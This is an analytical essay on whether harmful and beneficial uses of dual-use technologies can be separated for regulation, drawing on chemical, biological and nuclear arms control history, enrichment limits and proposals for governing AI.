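# Separating harmful from beneficial uses of a technology as a condition for restricting it

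## What it means to separate harmful from beneficial use

Many technologies have both good and bad uses, and how hard it is to write a rule that stops only the bad ones depends on the technology. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains too little of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction to work in a bomb without further enrichment, so a rule can permit that fuel and forbid the more enriched material that a weapon needs. But the cipher that protects a bank's transfers protects a criminal's messages equally well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to cryptography, noting that both run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate applications, and can protect as well as harm. In a RAND podcast (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra made a similar point about AI models with strong capabilities in biology, which could support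 medical research or help a malicious user design a weapon.

Technologies like these are usually called dual-use, a term with two different meanings. In export control, a dual-use item has both civil and military uses, which is the definition EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, gives for the EU's current regulation. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, Acton and Lin, 2016) contrasts definitions like this, based on an item's characteristics, with definitions based on its users and context, such as a 2004 account by the US National Academy of Sciences of biology that serves "human betterment" or bioterrorism. One contributor to *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) dates the newer sense, of beneficial and harmful uses, to 2001, when Australian researchers inadvertently made an extremely lethal poxvirus. The same contributor gives examples of how the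 two meanings differ. Treating a soldier's post-traumatic stress is both a military and a beneficial use, while a highly lethal virus that nobody can control after release is an unpredictable weapon for an army but might suit an apocalyptic cult.

For the general question of restriction, the broader sense of "dual-use" is the useful one, meaning that a technology has both beneficial and harmful applications. AI policymakers have not settled on this definition. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition for AI and used one from a 2023 US executive order, which lists grave dangers but does not mention benefits.

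Separability is the degree to which a rule can stop the harmful uses of a technology while leaving the beneficial ones intact. It matters more than whether a technology is dual-use, because almost everything is dual-use in the broad sense, including kitchen knives. Separability depends on both the technology and the rule, since a clumsy rule can fail to separate uses that a better one would. Every rule also needs a marker, an observable property that determines what the rule covers, such as enrichment level for uranium, key length for ciphers or a chemical's name on a customs form. Two related concepts from arms control are distinguishability, how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy.

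### Where a rule can draw its line

Legislators can draw the line between harmful and beneficial use by material, quantity, product property, activity, user or purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 member states (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), uses most of these at once. It lists materials in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. It also sets quantities. A plant with a capacity below 1 tonne a year for the chemicals in question does not count as a weapons production facility under Article II, according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The same article bans munitions based on a property, being specifically designed to cause harm through toxic chemicals, and treats the activity of filling them as weapons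 production.

Drawing the line according to who the user is is more familiar from banking and trade. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that AI developers check customers against lists of known scammers or against the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. They also describe combining a restriction on what a model produces with one on who uses it. A company could keep a drug-discovery model behind an online interface, block any output above a set level of toxicity, and approve exceptions for researchers who develop countermeasures.

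Society can intervene early or late in the sequence of events that leads to harm. An official who controls a raw material or a computer chip acts early but knows little about what the buyer will do with it, while a police officer investigating an attack knows a great deal but acts late. Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the Misuse Chain, and they argue that early restrictions are often blunt because so little is known about the eventual use. For example, a thief and a security professional may ask the same question about how to break into a computer network. Societies therefore mostly prefer punishing crimes to restricting the means of committing them. On this account, the exceptions are harms that defence and punishment handle badly, and the standard example is nuclear weapons.

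### The general purpose criterion

Two treaties separate harmful from beneficial use by purpose. One of them, the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor (a chemical from which a toxic one is made), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. Arms-control lawyers use the term "general purpose criterion" for a rule like this, which bans any item for all purposes outside a permitted list.

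A state may own tear gas and its police may use it on a riot, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon if an army uses it as a method of warfare, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Chlorine is a more serious example. It is on none of the treaty's schedules and industry uses it all over the world, yet attackers have used it as a weapon, as the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* records. Banning chlorine by name would be absurd, but a treaty that covered only named chemicals would not have covered the attacks. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, holds that the schedules "never could be" comprehensive and that the purpose criterion is central to the treaty's health. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* describes the treaty's definition as meant to cover unknown and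 future chemicals as well as known ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention works in much the same way. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful, protective or medical justification. NTI, a non-profit organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction, traces this formula to a British draft of 1969. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has 189 parties.

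A line based on purpose is weak because nobody can observe a purpose. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, writes that hostile intentions "cannot be verified". The formula about types and quantities offers some evidence of purpose, since a laboratory that claims to study antidotes but holds tonnes of poison has contradicted itself. But the parties to the biological treaty never agreed how much of any agent a given peaceful purpose requires, and the treaty does not oblige them to declare what they hold. The Soviet Union did declare that it possessed no banned agents or weapons, but the declaration was false. Goldblat adds that material accounting, which works well in some other arms agreements, is not practicable for biological agents. The treaty does not restrict research, perhaps because civilian research is so hard to distinguish from military research.

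The chemical treaty has the same criterion but supports it with schedules, declarations and inspections, which give officials something to compare with a state's stated purpose. The OPCW also applies what it calls the principle of consistency, under which the type and amount of a chemical must fit the peaceful purpose its owner claims. The treaty therefore defines the offence by purpose but relies on more easily checked facts, such as type and amount, as evidence.

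### Four tests of a workable line

A line that separates harmful from beneficial use in practice, and not only on paper, has to pass four tests:

1. The marker tracks the harm.
2. The beneficial use survives on the permitted side at a bearable cost.
3. Crossing the line is slow or visible.
4. The line survives technical change and substitution, which is the move to an uncontrolled material, product or method once a rule restricts the original one.

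The general purpose criterion tracks the harm by definition, leaves peaceful chemistry free, and covers a newly invented poison without amendment. But it works only if someone can detect violations. A list of named chemicals has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because a customs officer can apply it in minutes but it misses chlorine.

Whether the burden of a restriction is bearable depends on more than lost sales. Anderljung and Hazell note that if fear of misuse keeps academics away from the most advanced AI models, society also becomes less able to scrutinise those models. Speed matters too, because a state can obey the law for years and then break it. This is part of Goldblat's worry about biological agents. Once a country has developed them, in facilities that look like any others, it can quickly produce significant quantities, and outsiders would have little warning.

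Technical change weakens the lines between harmful and beneficial use even when nobody tries to evade them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences observed that high-precision manufacturing tools had become commodity products over two decades, so that a well-funded terrorist group could afford a complete workshop. A restriction that depended on those tools being scarce would have lost its effect without any change in its wording. Clear lines are fair and easy to apply, but they can also help deliberate evaders by showing them where to stop, which is one reason courts like to keep some room for judgment. Anderljung and Hazell compare speed cameras, which work poorly once drivers know where they are, with tax authorities, which keep their detection methods vague.

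### The two errors

Any imperfect marker of harmful use leads to two kinds of mistake, blocking harmless uses and allowing harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell found both in the word filters on image generators of the time. A filter might refuse a harmless request because it contained the phrase "breast stroke", while a user could get a violent picture by describing a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

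How much each error matters depends on how rare the harmful use is. When it is very rare, even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Raising the catch rate would hardly help, since the filter misses only five harmful requests. To make even half the alarms genuine at the same catch rate, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredfold.

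Whether such a filter is worth having depends on what the two errors cost. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to set this out, as the product of a Value Ratio and a Targetedness Ratio:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

The first two factors make up the Value Ratio and the other two the Targetedness Ratio. (The verbal definition of targetedness mistakenly divides use by misuse, but the formula has them the right way round.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm the rule prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. With the numbers above, and assuming that a flag stops a request completely, the rule breaks even when one harmful request does about 105 times as much damage as one harmless request does good. Rude pictures may not do enough harm to meet that threshold. Help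 with a weapon of mass destruction would easily meet it, and the more pressing problem would be the five harmful requests that got through.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If an independent check of the same accuracy examines only the 10,094 flagged requests, it will again flag about 90 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the requests still flagged are harmful. However, about ten harmful requests now pass instead of five. The gain will usually be smaller because real checks are seldom independent, and a request that one filter misclassifies is likely to be misclassified by the next. Anderljung and Hazell still recommend a similar approach, in which a user's behaviour is monitored over many outputs and those who repeatedly trigger the filter are investigated.

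### Whether restriction needs separability

One view is that separability is a condition for restriction, because a rule that cannot spare the good uses will either do more harm than it prevents or be abandoned when the people it obstructs object. A weaker view is that separability merely helps, by making a restriction less burdensome and easier to defend. A third view is that regulators and engineers can create separability where the technology lacks it, through inspection, licensing or redesign.

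The strict view is too strong in principle. If the harm is large enough, preventing it outweighs the benefits lost to a badly targeted rule, or even a total ban. Anderljung and Hazell say that for capabilities that do more harm than good, such as software made to undress people in photographs, a restriction that destroys their value is "a blessing, not a curse". But a justified ban can still fail, and whether states will agree to it, obey it and enforce it is an empirical question.

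The chemical weapons treaty is often cited in that dispute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of the hardware behind AI, claims that the treaty's model works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use, because of transparency, verification and coordinated enforcement. Although this seems to count against separability as a condition, the example may fit the third view better, because declarations and inspections are how an outsider tells a pesticide plant from a weapons plant. The treaty's designers built a division that the chemistry did not supply. The proposal also says that chemical weapons are not dual-use, which is hard to reconcile with chlorine's use both as a weapon and in industry.

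Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Comparisons across many weapons can show whether separable technologies attract more agreements, but can't easily show whether separability is the cause. The histories of nuclear, encryption and pathogen controls show in detail how attempts to separate harmful from beneficial use succeeded or failed, but each covers a single case. Studies of drug precursors and redesigned products can measure what happened before and after a control, which is better evidence of causation, but the stakes and actors differ from those in arms control. For AI, test scores can show whether dangerous and useful skills improve together, and experiments can show whether developers can remove the dangerous ones. Records from deployed systems show how filters behave with real users, but only when companies publish them. A statute is evidence of what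 legislators were willing to accept, but much weaker evidence that the rule works.

The historical cases need careful interpretation because the famous ones are not a random sample. Research that draws lessons for AI from arms control, including *Governing dual-use technologies*, tends to start from agreements that exist. When negotiators gave up because they found no line between harmful and beneficial uses, they left no treaty to study. This alone would make it look as if restricted technologies are usually separable. Other cases are famous because they ended in a public quarrel, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. A government therefore cannot estimate its odds by counting well-known successes and failures. However, a single well-documented restriction that lasted without a workable line is enough to refute the claim that no restriction can last without one.

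## Theories of which technologies can be divided, and the comparative data

### The atomic line of 1946

In March 1946 the US State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for the international control of atomic energy named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the work on it. It was an early attempt to divide a whole technology into permitted and forbidden parts. The report proposed giving an international agency a monopoly of "dangerous" activities, while nations, companies and universities carried on "safe" ones freely. It rejected leaving all atomic work to nations under inspection, on the grounds that this would breed suspicion and deceit. It also rejected having the agency own everything, because a total monopoly "would be hard to live under" and might lose the plan support.

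The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 classed an activity as safe if, with a minimum of supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to atomic weapons, whatever its operators intended. An activity was dangerous if it solved, as it stood or after subtle alteration, any one of the main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into enough material of the right quality, or building the weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. So did enrichment, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors. The test was meant to avoid any inquiry into intent, unlike the general purpose criterion of the later chemical and biological weapons treaties, which depends on what an owner intends.

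Large power reactors were harder to classify, and for these the report relied on denaturing. Denaturing a nuclear explosive means mixing in an isotope with the same chemical properties, which makes the material unsuitable for weapons but leaves it useful as fuel. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two again, so an owner who wanted the explosive back would need a smaller version of the wartime separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The report estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, and it classed these reactors as safe if someone supervised their design, construction and operation.

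Many readers took denaturing for a complete solution, partly because the technical facts were secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gathered a group of its scientists to correct this impression, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. The twelve signatories included Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Robert Oppenheimer, who had also helped write the original report. They denied that denaturing alone could provide adequate safety, and pointed out that the report had never claimed this. They said that building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but that the processing would take only some months if the plants already existed. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

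This correction matters for any rule that relies on a physical property. Denatured fuel was safer only if somebody could also find out what else its owner had built. Under the report's plan, safe reactors also depended on dangerous ones to make their fuel, with each kilowatt from a safe reactor requiring about one kilowatt from dangerous reactors. The safe half of the industry could therefore exist only if an international agency ran the dangerous half. Governments never created an agency with that monopoly, so nobody learned whether the division would have held. The report warned that the dividing line "will not stay fixed", because new weapon designs might one day make denatured material usable, and that an agency unable to re-examine the line would not deserve confidence.

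### Distinguishability and integration

The scientists of 1946 reasoned from the physics of a single technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe looked for properties that would explain arms control across all technologies. Their starting point is that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so being dual use cannot by itself explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. Their explanation uses two properties, distinguishability and integration, which vary between technologies and can change over time.

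They judge distinguishability by four attributes. The first is physical characteristics. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, while a dangerous microbe is invisible and may have peaceful uses. The second is the development pathway (how far military and civilian versions share designs, equipment and manufacturing methods). The third is doctrine and deployment, because an army may station or operate a machine in ways no civilian would. The fourth is the speed of conversion, since a slow change from civilian to military use gives other states time to notice.

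Integration has two attributes, which Vaynman and Volpe borrow from economic research on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of each additional unit, and it matters because cheap technologies spread. They assess integration separately in the armed forces and the civilian economy, since the two can differ. Armies use artillery widely, but it has almost no civilian role beyond avalanche control. Chemical weapons are a specialised military tool, but related technologies are found throughout civilian industry.

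Distinguishability determines how much information states need to verify an agreement, and integration determines how much revealing that information could harm them. Suppose that two states agree to ban armed drones. A factory for civilian drones could secretly make armed ones, so inspectors would have to look inside. They would also learn about the country's capacity to build other military drones, which would help an enemy choose targets, and about power systems that commercial rivals might copy. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem. They could limit the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction.

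Vaynman and Volpe combine the two dimensions into four predictions. The table lists each prediction and the number of historical episodes they place in that category.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Inspection would disclose too much, but states need little of it. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
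| **Military use hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspection and can tolerate it. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspection and cannot tolerate it. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology from 1970 |

### What happened across 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, whether or not anyone negotiated about it. This reduces the selection bias that comes from drawing lessons only from successful treaties. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and used historical accounts to find negotiations that failed. The list has 24 technologies. A few changed character over time, and splitting those by period gives 29 episodes.

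Vaynman and Volpe do not give an overall success rate, but their case descriptions allow a rough count. Observers could easily distinguish military use in 18 episodes. States agreed some limit in 15 of these, and in the other three (airships, railway guns and torpedoes) the victors of a war imposed limits on the losers. Military use was hard to distinguish in 11 episodes, and states agreed limits in only four of them: nuclear technology, chemical technology, and biotechnology in both its early and its modern period. The contrast is large, although this count gives a weak limit the same weight as a total ban. It fits the view that separability makes restriction easier, but the four agreements are inconsistent with the view that restriction is impossible without it.

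Military and civilian uses of long-range rockets became easier to separate over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but according to a 1962 estimate, the civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. American negotiators therefore asked to inspect facilities for both missiles and space launchers. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had doubts, since inspectors might learn about US warheads, and they privately concluded that opening production plants to inspectors was not in the national interest.

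By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles looked different. Space launchers had grown larger, still used liquid fuel, and flew from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles went into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers, and they tended to use solid fuel, which kept them ready to fire at short notice. In a 1971 estimate, US analysts easily told the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements of that decade limited intercontinental missiles. The separation arose because missiles had to survive an attack while space launchers had to lift heavier loads, not because anyone designed it for arms control, and it may not last. Vaynman and Volpe note that China and Iran have both used mobile launchers for space rockets, and that production of missiles and space launchers is more closely linked there than it was in the superpowers.

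The missile agreements have other possible explanations. After the Cuban missile crisis both superpowers wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and by the 1970s they had reached rough parity and their spy satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a shared interest in restraint cannot explain the information problem that made the 1964 talks fail, and that the 1971 estimate emphasised differences between the rockets rather than better cameras. The estimate is good evidence of what intelligence analysts thought, but it cannot show how much each factor contributed, because all of them changed within the same few years.

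Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites were so simple that their orbits and radio signals often revealed their purpose. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst concluded that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification, because American officials trusted their own surveillance. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, since ballistic missiles delivered warheads better.

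During the 1970s satellites became more versatile, and spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses for communication and surveying. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but could not devise a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the required inspections carried an unacceptable risk of disclosure.

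Bad relations between the superpowers do not fully explain why the first anti-satellite talks stalled, because the same governments signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while those talks were under way. In 1987 they agreed to highly intrusive inspections for a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. However, the harmful and beneficial uses of space technology became harder to distinguish in the same decade that the technology became more widely integrated, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in this case. The effect of distinguishability is easier to isolate in the rocket case, because rockets remained a niche technology throughout.

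### Nuclear technology without a natural divide

Vaynman and Volpe code nuclear energy as hard to distinguish on all four attributes, although people often cite it as the model of a separable technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it until it is fit for a bomb, and a civilian reprocessing plant extracts plutonium that could be used in a weapon. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". During negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the lead American negotiator, William Foster, said that a comprehensive definition of the forbidden activities was not possible. The treaty banned acquiring nuclear weapons but left it legal to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

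This coding is consistent with the fact that ordinary reactor fuel cannot work in a bomb without further enrichment, because the coding concerns the plant rather than the material. Measuring enrichment can distinguish one batch of uranium from another, but it cannot show what the plant will make next month, so inspectors have to keep measuring. Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear control works as well as it does because states can tolerate this continued inspection. Nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who sees all of them learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb, since this gave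 it less reason to attack.

The nuclear case therefore supports the view that institutions can separate harmful from beneficial uses even when the technology itself does not, provided that inspections reveal little beyond compliance. A country defeated in war can be made to accept more revealing inspections. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany after 1918, when many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and commercial goods. Allied inspectors had orders to distinguish general machinery from machinery for war, but often could not. One firm made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war.

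### How far to trust the coding

The numbers in this study rest on judgement. Under its code book, researchers weigh each technology's attributes by relative importance and then choose "high" or "low", without a formula. The researchers knew how the negotiations had turned out, and the team that proposed the theory also decided whether each case supported it. A sceptic who recoded a few borderline episodes could change the results considerably, because one category has only two episodes and another has five.

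Some of the predictions are also hard to refute. For technologies that are niche but hard to distinguish, the theory predicts "modest prospects", which is compatible with both success and failure. Vaynman and Volpe count both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support for this prediction. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a technology for which the theory predicts that agreements will fail, but they treat it as confirmation because it lacks adequate verification. These readings are defensible, since the theory is mainly about which obstacles negotiators meet. The best evidence for it is therefore the archival record of officials complaining about those obstacles, and the tally of agreements is secondary.

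Vaynman and Volpe's study covers complete weapons and weapon platforms. It excludes components, enabling technologies, support functions such as cryptology, and means of production, and so leaves out the past technologies most like AI. A trial coding of excluded examples classed both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe had a scrupulous reason for leaving such technologies out. States had little to gain from mutual limits on them, so the absence of treaties would have made the theory look better supported than it was. Because the study covers only agreements, it includes those among supplier states to limit exports, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but not controls that one government imposes alone, such as the US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.

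A technology that is nearly impossible to control between rival states can be quite easy for a government to regulate at home, because the government can inspect a factory without handing secrets to a rival and has courts and police. Vaynman and Volpe place motor vehicles in the dead zone, and no arms control treaty limits ordinary cars and lorries, yet governments license drivers, register vehicles and enforce speed limits. Distinguishability also concerns the line between military and civilian use, so it does not cover a civilian criminal using a civilian product.

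### Whether AI can be divided

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside because any sign of the intended use is hidden in the software. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. But AI is also likely to be built into many other things across armies and economies, and a state that opened one system to inspection might expose the weaknesses of the rest. They do not expect this difficulty to disappear as the technology matures and its effects become clearer.

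Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to regulate conduct instead of capabilities. In space, for example, a rule might forbid destroying satellites but allow states to possess manoeuvrable spacecraft. Other states could then judge compliance by visible effects, without inspecting anything. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage, which they think may be tolerable. It probably is for a single damaged satellite, but a rule about conduct offers least protection against attacks too destructive to punish afterwards.

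Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and calls AI "completely inseparable". The paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on all of them. It argues that the same models, training methods and hardware serve both civilian and military purposes, so stopping military AI would mean stopping economically useful AI as well. Dasdan wrote this preliminary working paper with AI assistance, and its comparison is less secure than its confident language suggests. It lists nuclear technology as separable by enrichment level, whereas Vaynman and Volpe, with far more historical detail, reach the opposite conclusion. It also cites the rapid growth of drone forces in the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that governance fails under pressure, but two states already at war are a poor test of what rivals might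 agree to in peacetime.

Calling AI inseparable as a whole also overlooks differences between its parts. In *The GPT Dilemma* ("GPT" here means "general-purpose technology"), Hickey (2024) applied Vaynman and Volpe's concept of distinguishability to each stage in the making and use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software built around a model, and high for the hardware it is deployed in, such as a missile system. These ratings are reasoned estimates, not measurements.

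Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses broad data that reveal little about a model's purpose. The smaller datasets used in fine-tuning reveal more, since a collection of satellite images of missile sites suggests a military customer, but using fine-tuning to convert a civilian model to military use is also cheap. Civilian and military uses become harder to separate as general models improve, because skills such as long-term planning help both businesses and military commands. Hickey draws on Volpe (2019) for the point that a state must work out whether a rival's capability is military before it can ask whether it is offensive or defensive.

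The Aegis missile-defence system can intercept certain missiles and do little else, so a state that deploys it reveals something about its intentions. Hickey therefore recommends limiting weapon platforms rather than models, with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. Such limits would barely affect the economic uses of AI, but they would also miss every military use that needs no distinctive hardware, including cyber operations, intelligence analysis and weapons research. Inspectors could count missile launchers but would struggle to confirm which model a missile was running, since its owner can easily replace the software. On this analysis, the separable part of military AI is mostly the weapon, which supports the dead-zone forecast for the models more than it contradicts it.

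In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. A site with thousands of advanced chips draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so it is much easier to observe than software. Dasdan's claim that AI is unobservable because it is software overlooks this. However, observing a site does not show what it is used for, since the same cluster may serve a commercial product, permitted research and an intelligence agency. Daley's agreement would require both countries to declare any large run, whatever its purpose, and would provide warning without capping either country's capability.

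Verifying even this limited bargain could disclose sensitive information. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training workload, and could learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Daley proposes that designers aim for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system can confirm compliance while withholding everything else by technical means. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but whether anyone can do so against a hostile state is, in Daley's word, "conjecture".

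Better monitoring technology may help less than expected, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run also extracts more secrets from the permitted data. Daley describes a likely loop in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of espionage. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed the inspections. Seismologists later spent two decades testing methods together before states adopted a comprehensive ban. Daley recommends similar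 joint trials for AI but thinks they would have to run in much shorter cycles, because more efficient training methods can make an agreed amount of computation an outdated measure of what a model can do.

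## The nuclear record: enrichment limits and inspection

Unlike most dual-use technologies, uranium has a marker that instruments can measure, its enrichment level. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Inspectors can determine a sample's enrichment level without knowing the owner's intentions. Governments draw their main line at 20% uranium-235. Uranium below that level counts as low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at or above it counts as highly enriched (HEU).

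Different machines need different enrichment levels because uranium-238 absorbs many of the neutrons that would otherwise keep the reaction going. An ordinary power reactor can run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235 because it has a large core and uses water to slow its neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. A research reactor is much smaller and loses more neutrons through its surface. Its users also want an intense supply of neutrons, so its designers prefer richer fuel. Weapon-grade uranium is typically enriched above 90%.

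### How the line came to be at 20%

Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced the limit to a 1954 memorandum. In December 1953, President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. In August 1954, a National Security Council directive supported exporting research reactors, but only with fuel "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially defined that phrase, so Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had to propose a definition.

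Hafstad's memorandum set two enrichment limits. Using information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, he judged uranium enriched up to 10% to be safe in any quantity. He considered uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% acceptable only if each country's total stayed under a cap, which he set so that no country would receive enough for even one small weapon. He allowed enrichment as high as 20% because reactors using that fuel would need only about a fifth to a quarter more uranium-235 than American reactors running on weapon-grade fuel, a small sacrifice in cost and performance. The 20% limit was therefore a compromise between engineering and security, and its safety depended on the cap.

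The cap soon failed. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and a single one could use up most of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States abandoned the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapon-grade fuel, almost 2.7 tons of it in 1967 alone and almost 18 tons in total by 1978. Growing alarm about proliferation then led Washington to start converting research reactors back to LEU, which restored the 20% limit but not the cap on quantity. By 1980 an international study led by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described 20% as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons, although Hafstad had considered such material safe only in limited amounts.

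A better technical argument for 20% came half a century after the memorandum. Glaser (2005), in *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, compared fuels ranging from slightly enriched to weapon-grade. Lowering the enrichment makes fresh fuel less useful for a uranium bomb, but it also increases the share of uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium, another weapon material, inside the reactor. Glaser found that the overall risk is lowest just under 20%, and used this result to argue against proposals to fuel new research reactors at 20 to 50%. The result supports 20% for research reactors, which use small amounts of fuel. It does not show that material just below 20% is harmless, or that the same level suits a large power reactor.

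### The line marks material, not effort

A reader might suppose that 20% uranium is about a fifth of the way to a bomb. Measured by effort it is about nine tenths of the way. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work, which is roughly proportional to the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run. If a plant splits a quantity *F* of uranium feed into a quantity *P* of enriched product and a quantity *T* of depleted waste, known as tails, the work is

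*P*·V(*p*) + *T*·V(*t*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

and *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the feed. The table applies this formula to natural uranium with tails of 0.3%. Each row shows how much of the total work towards 90% the owner has already done on reaching that level.

| Enrichment | Where the level matters | Share of the work done |
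|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Ordinary power reactor fuel | 69% |
| 10% | Hafstad's level for "safe in any quantity" | 83% |
| 20% | Line between LEU and HEU | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 98% |

Counting the work per kilogram of uranium-235 instead gives slightly lower figures, such as 65% at 4.5% and 89% at 20%. The pattern arises because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 uranium atoms in total for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 22 at 4.5% enrichment and 5 at 20%, so most of the unwanted atoms are gone before the material is usable in a weapon.

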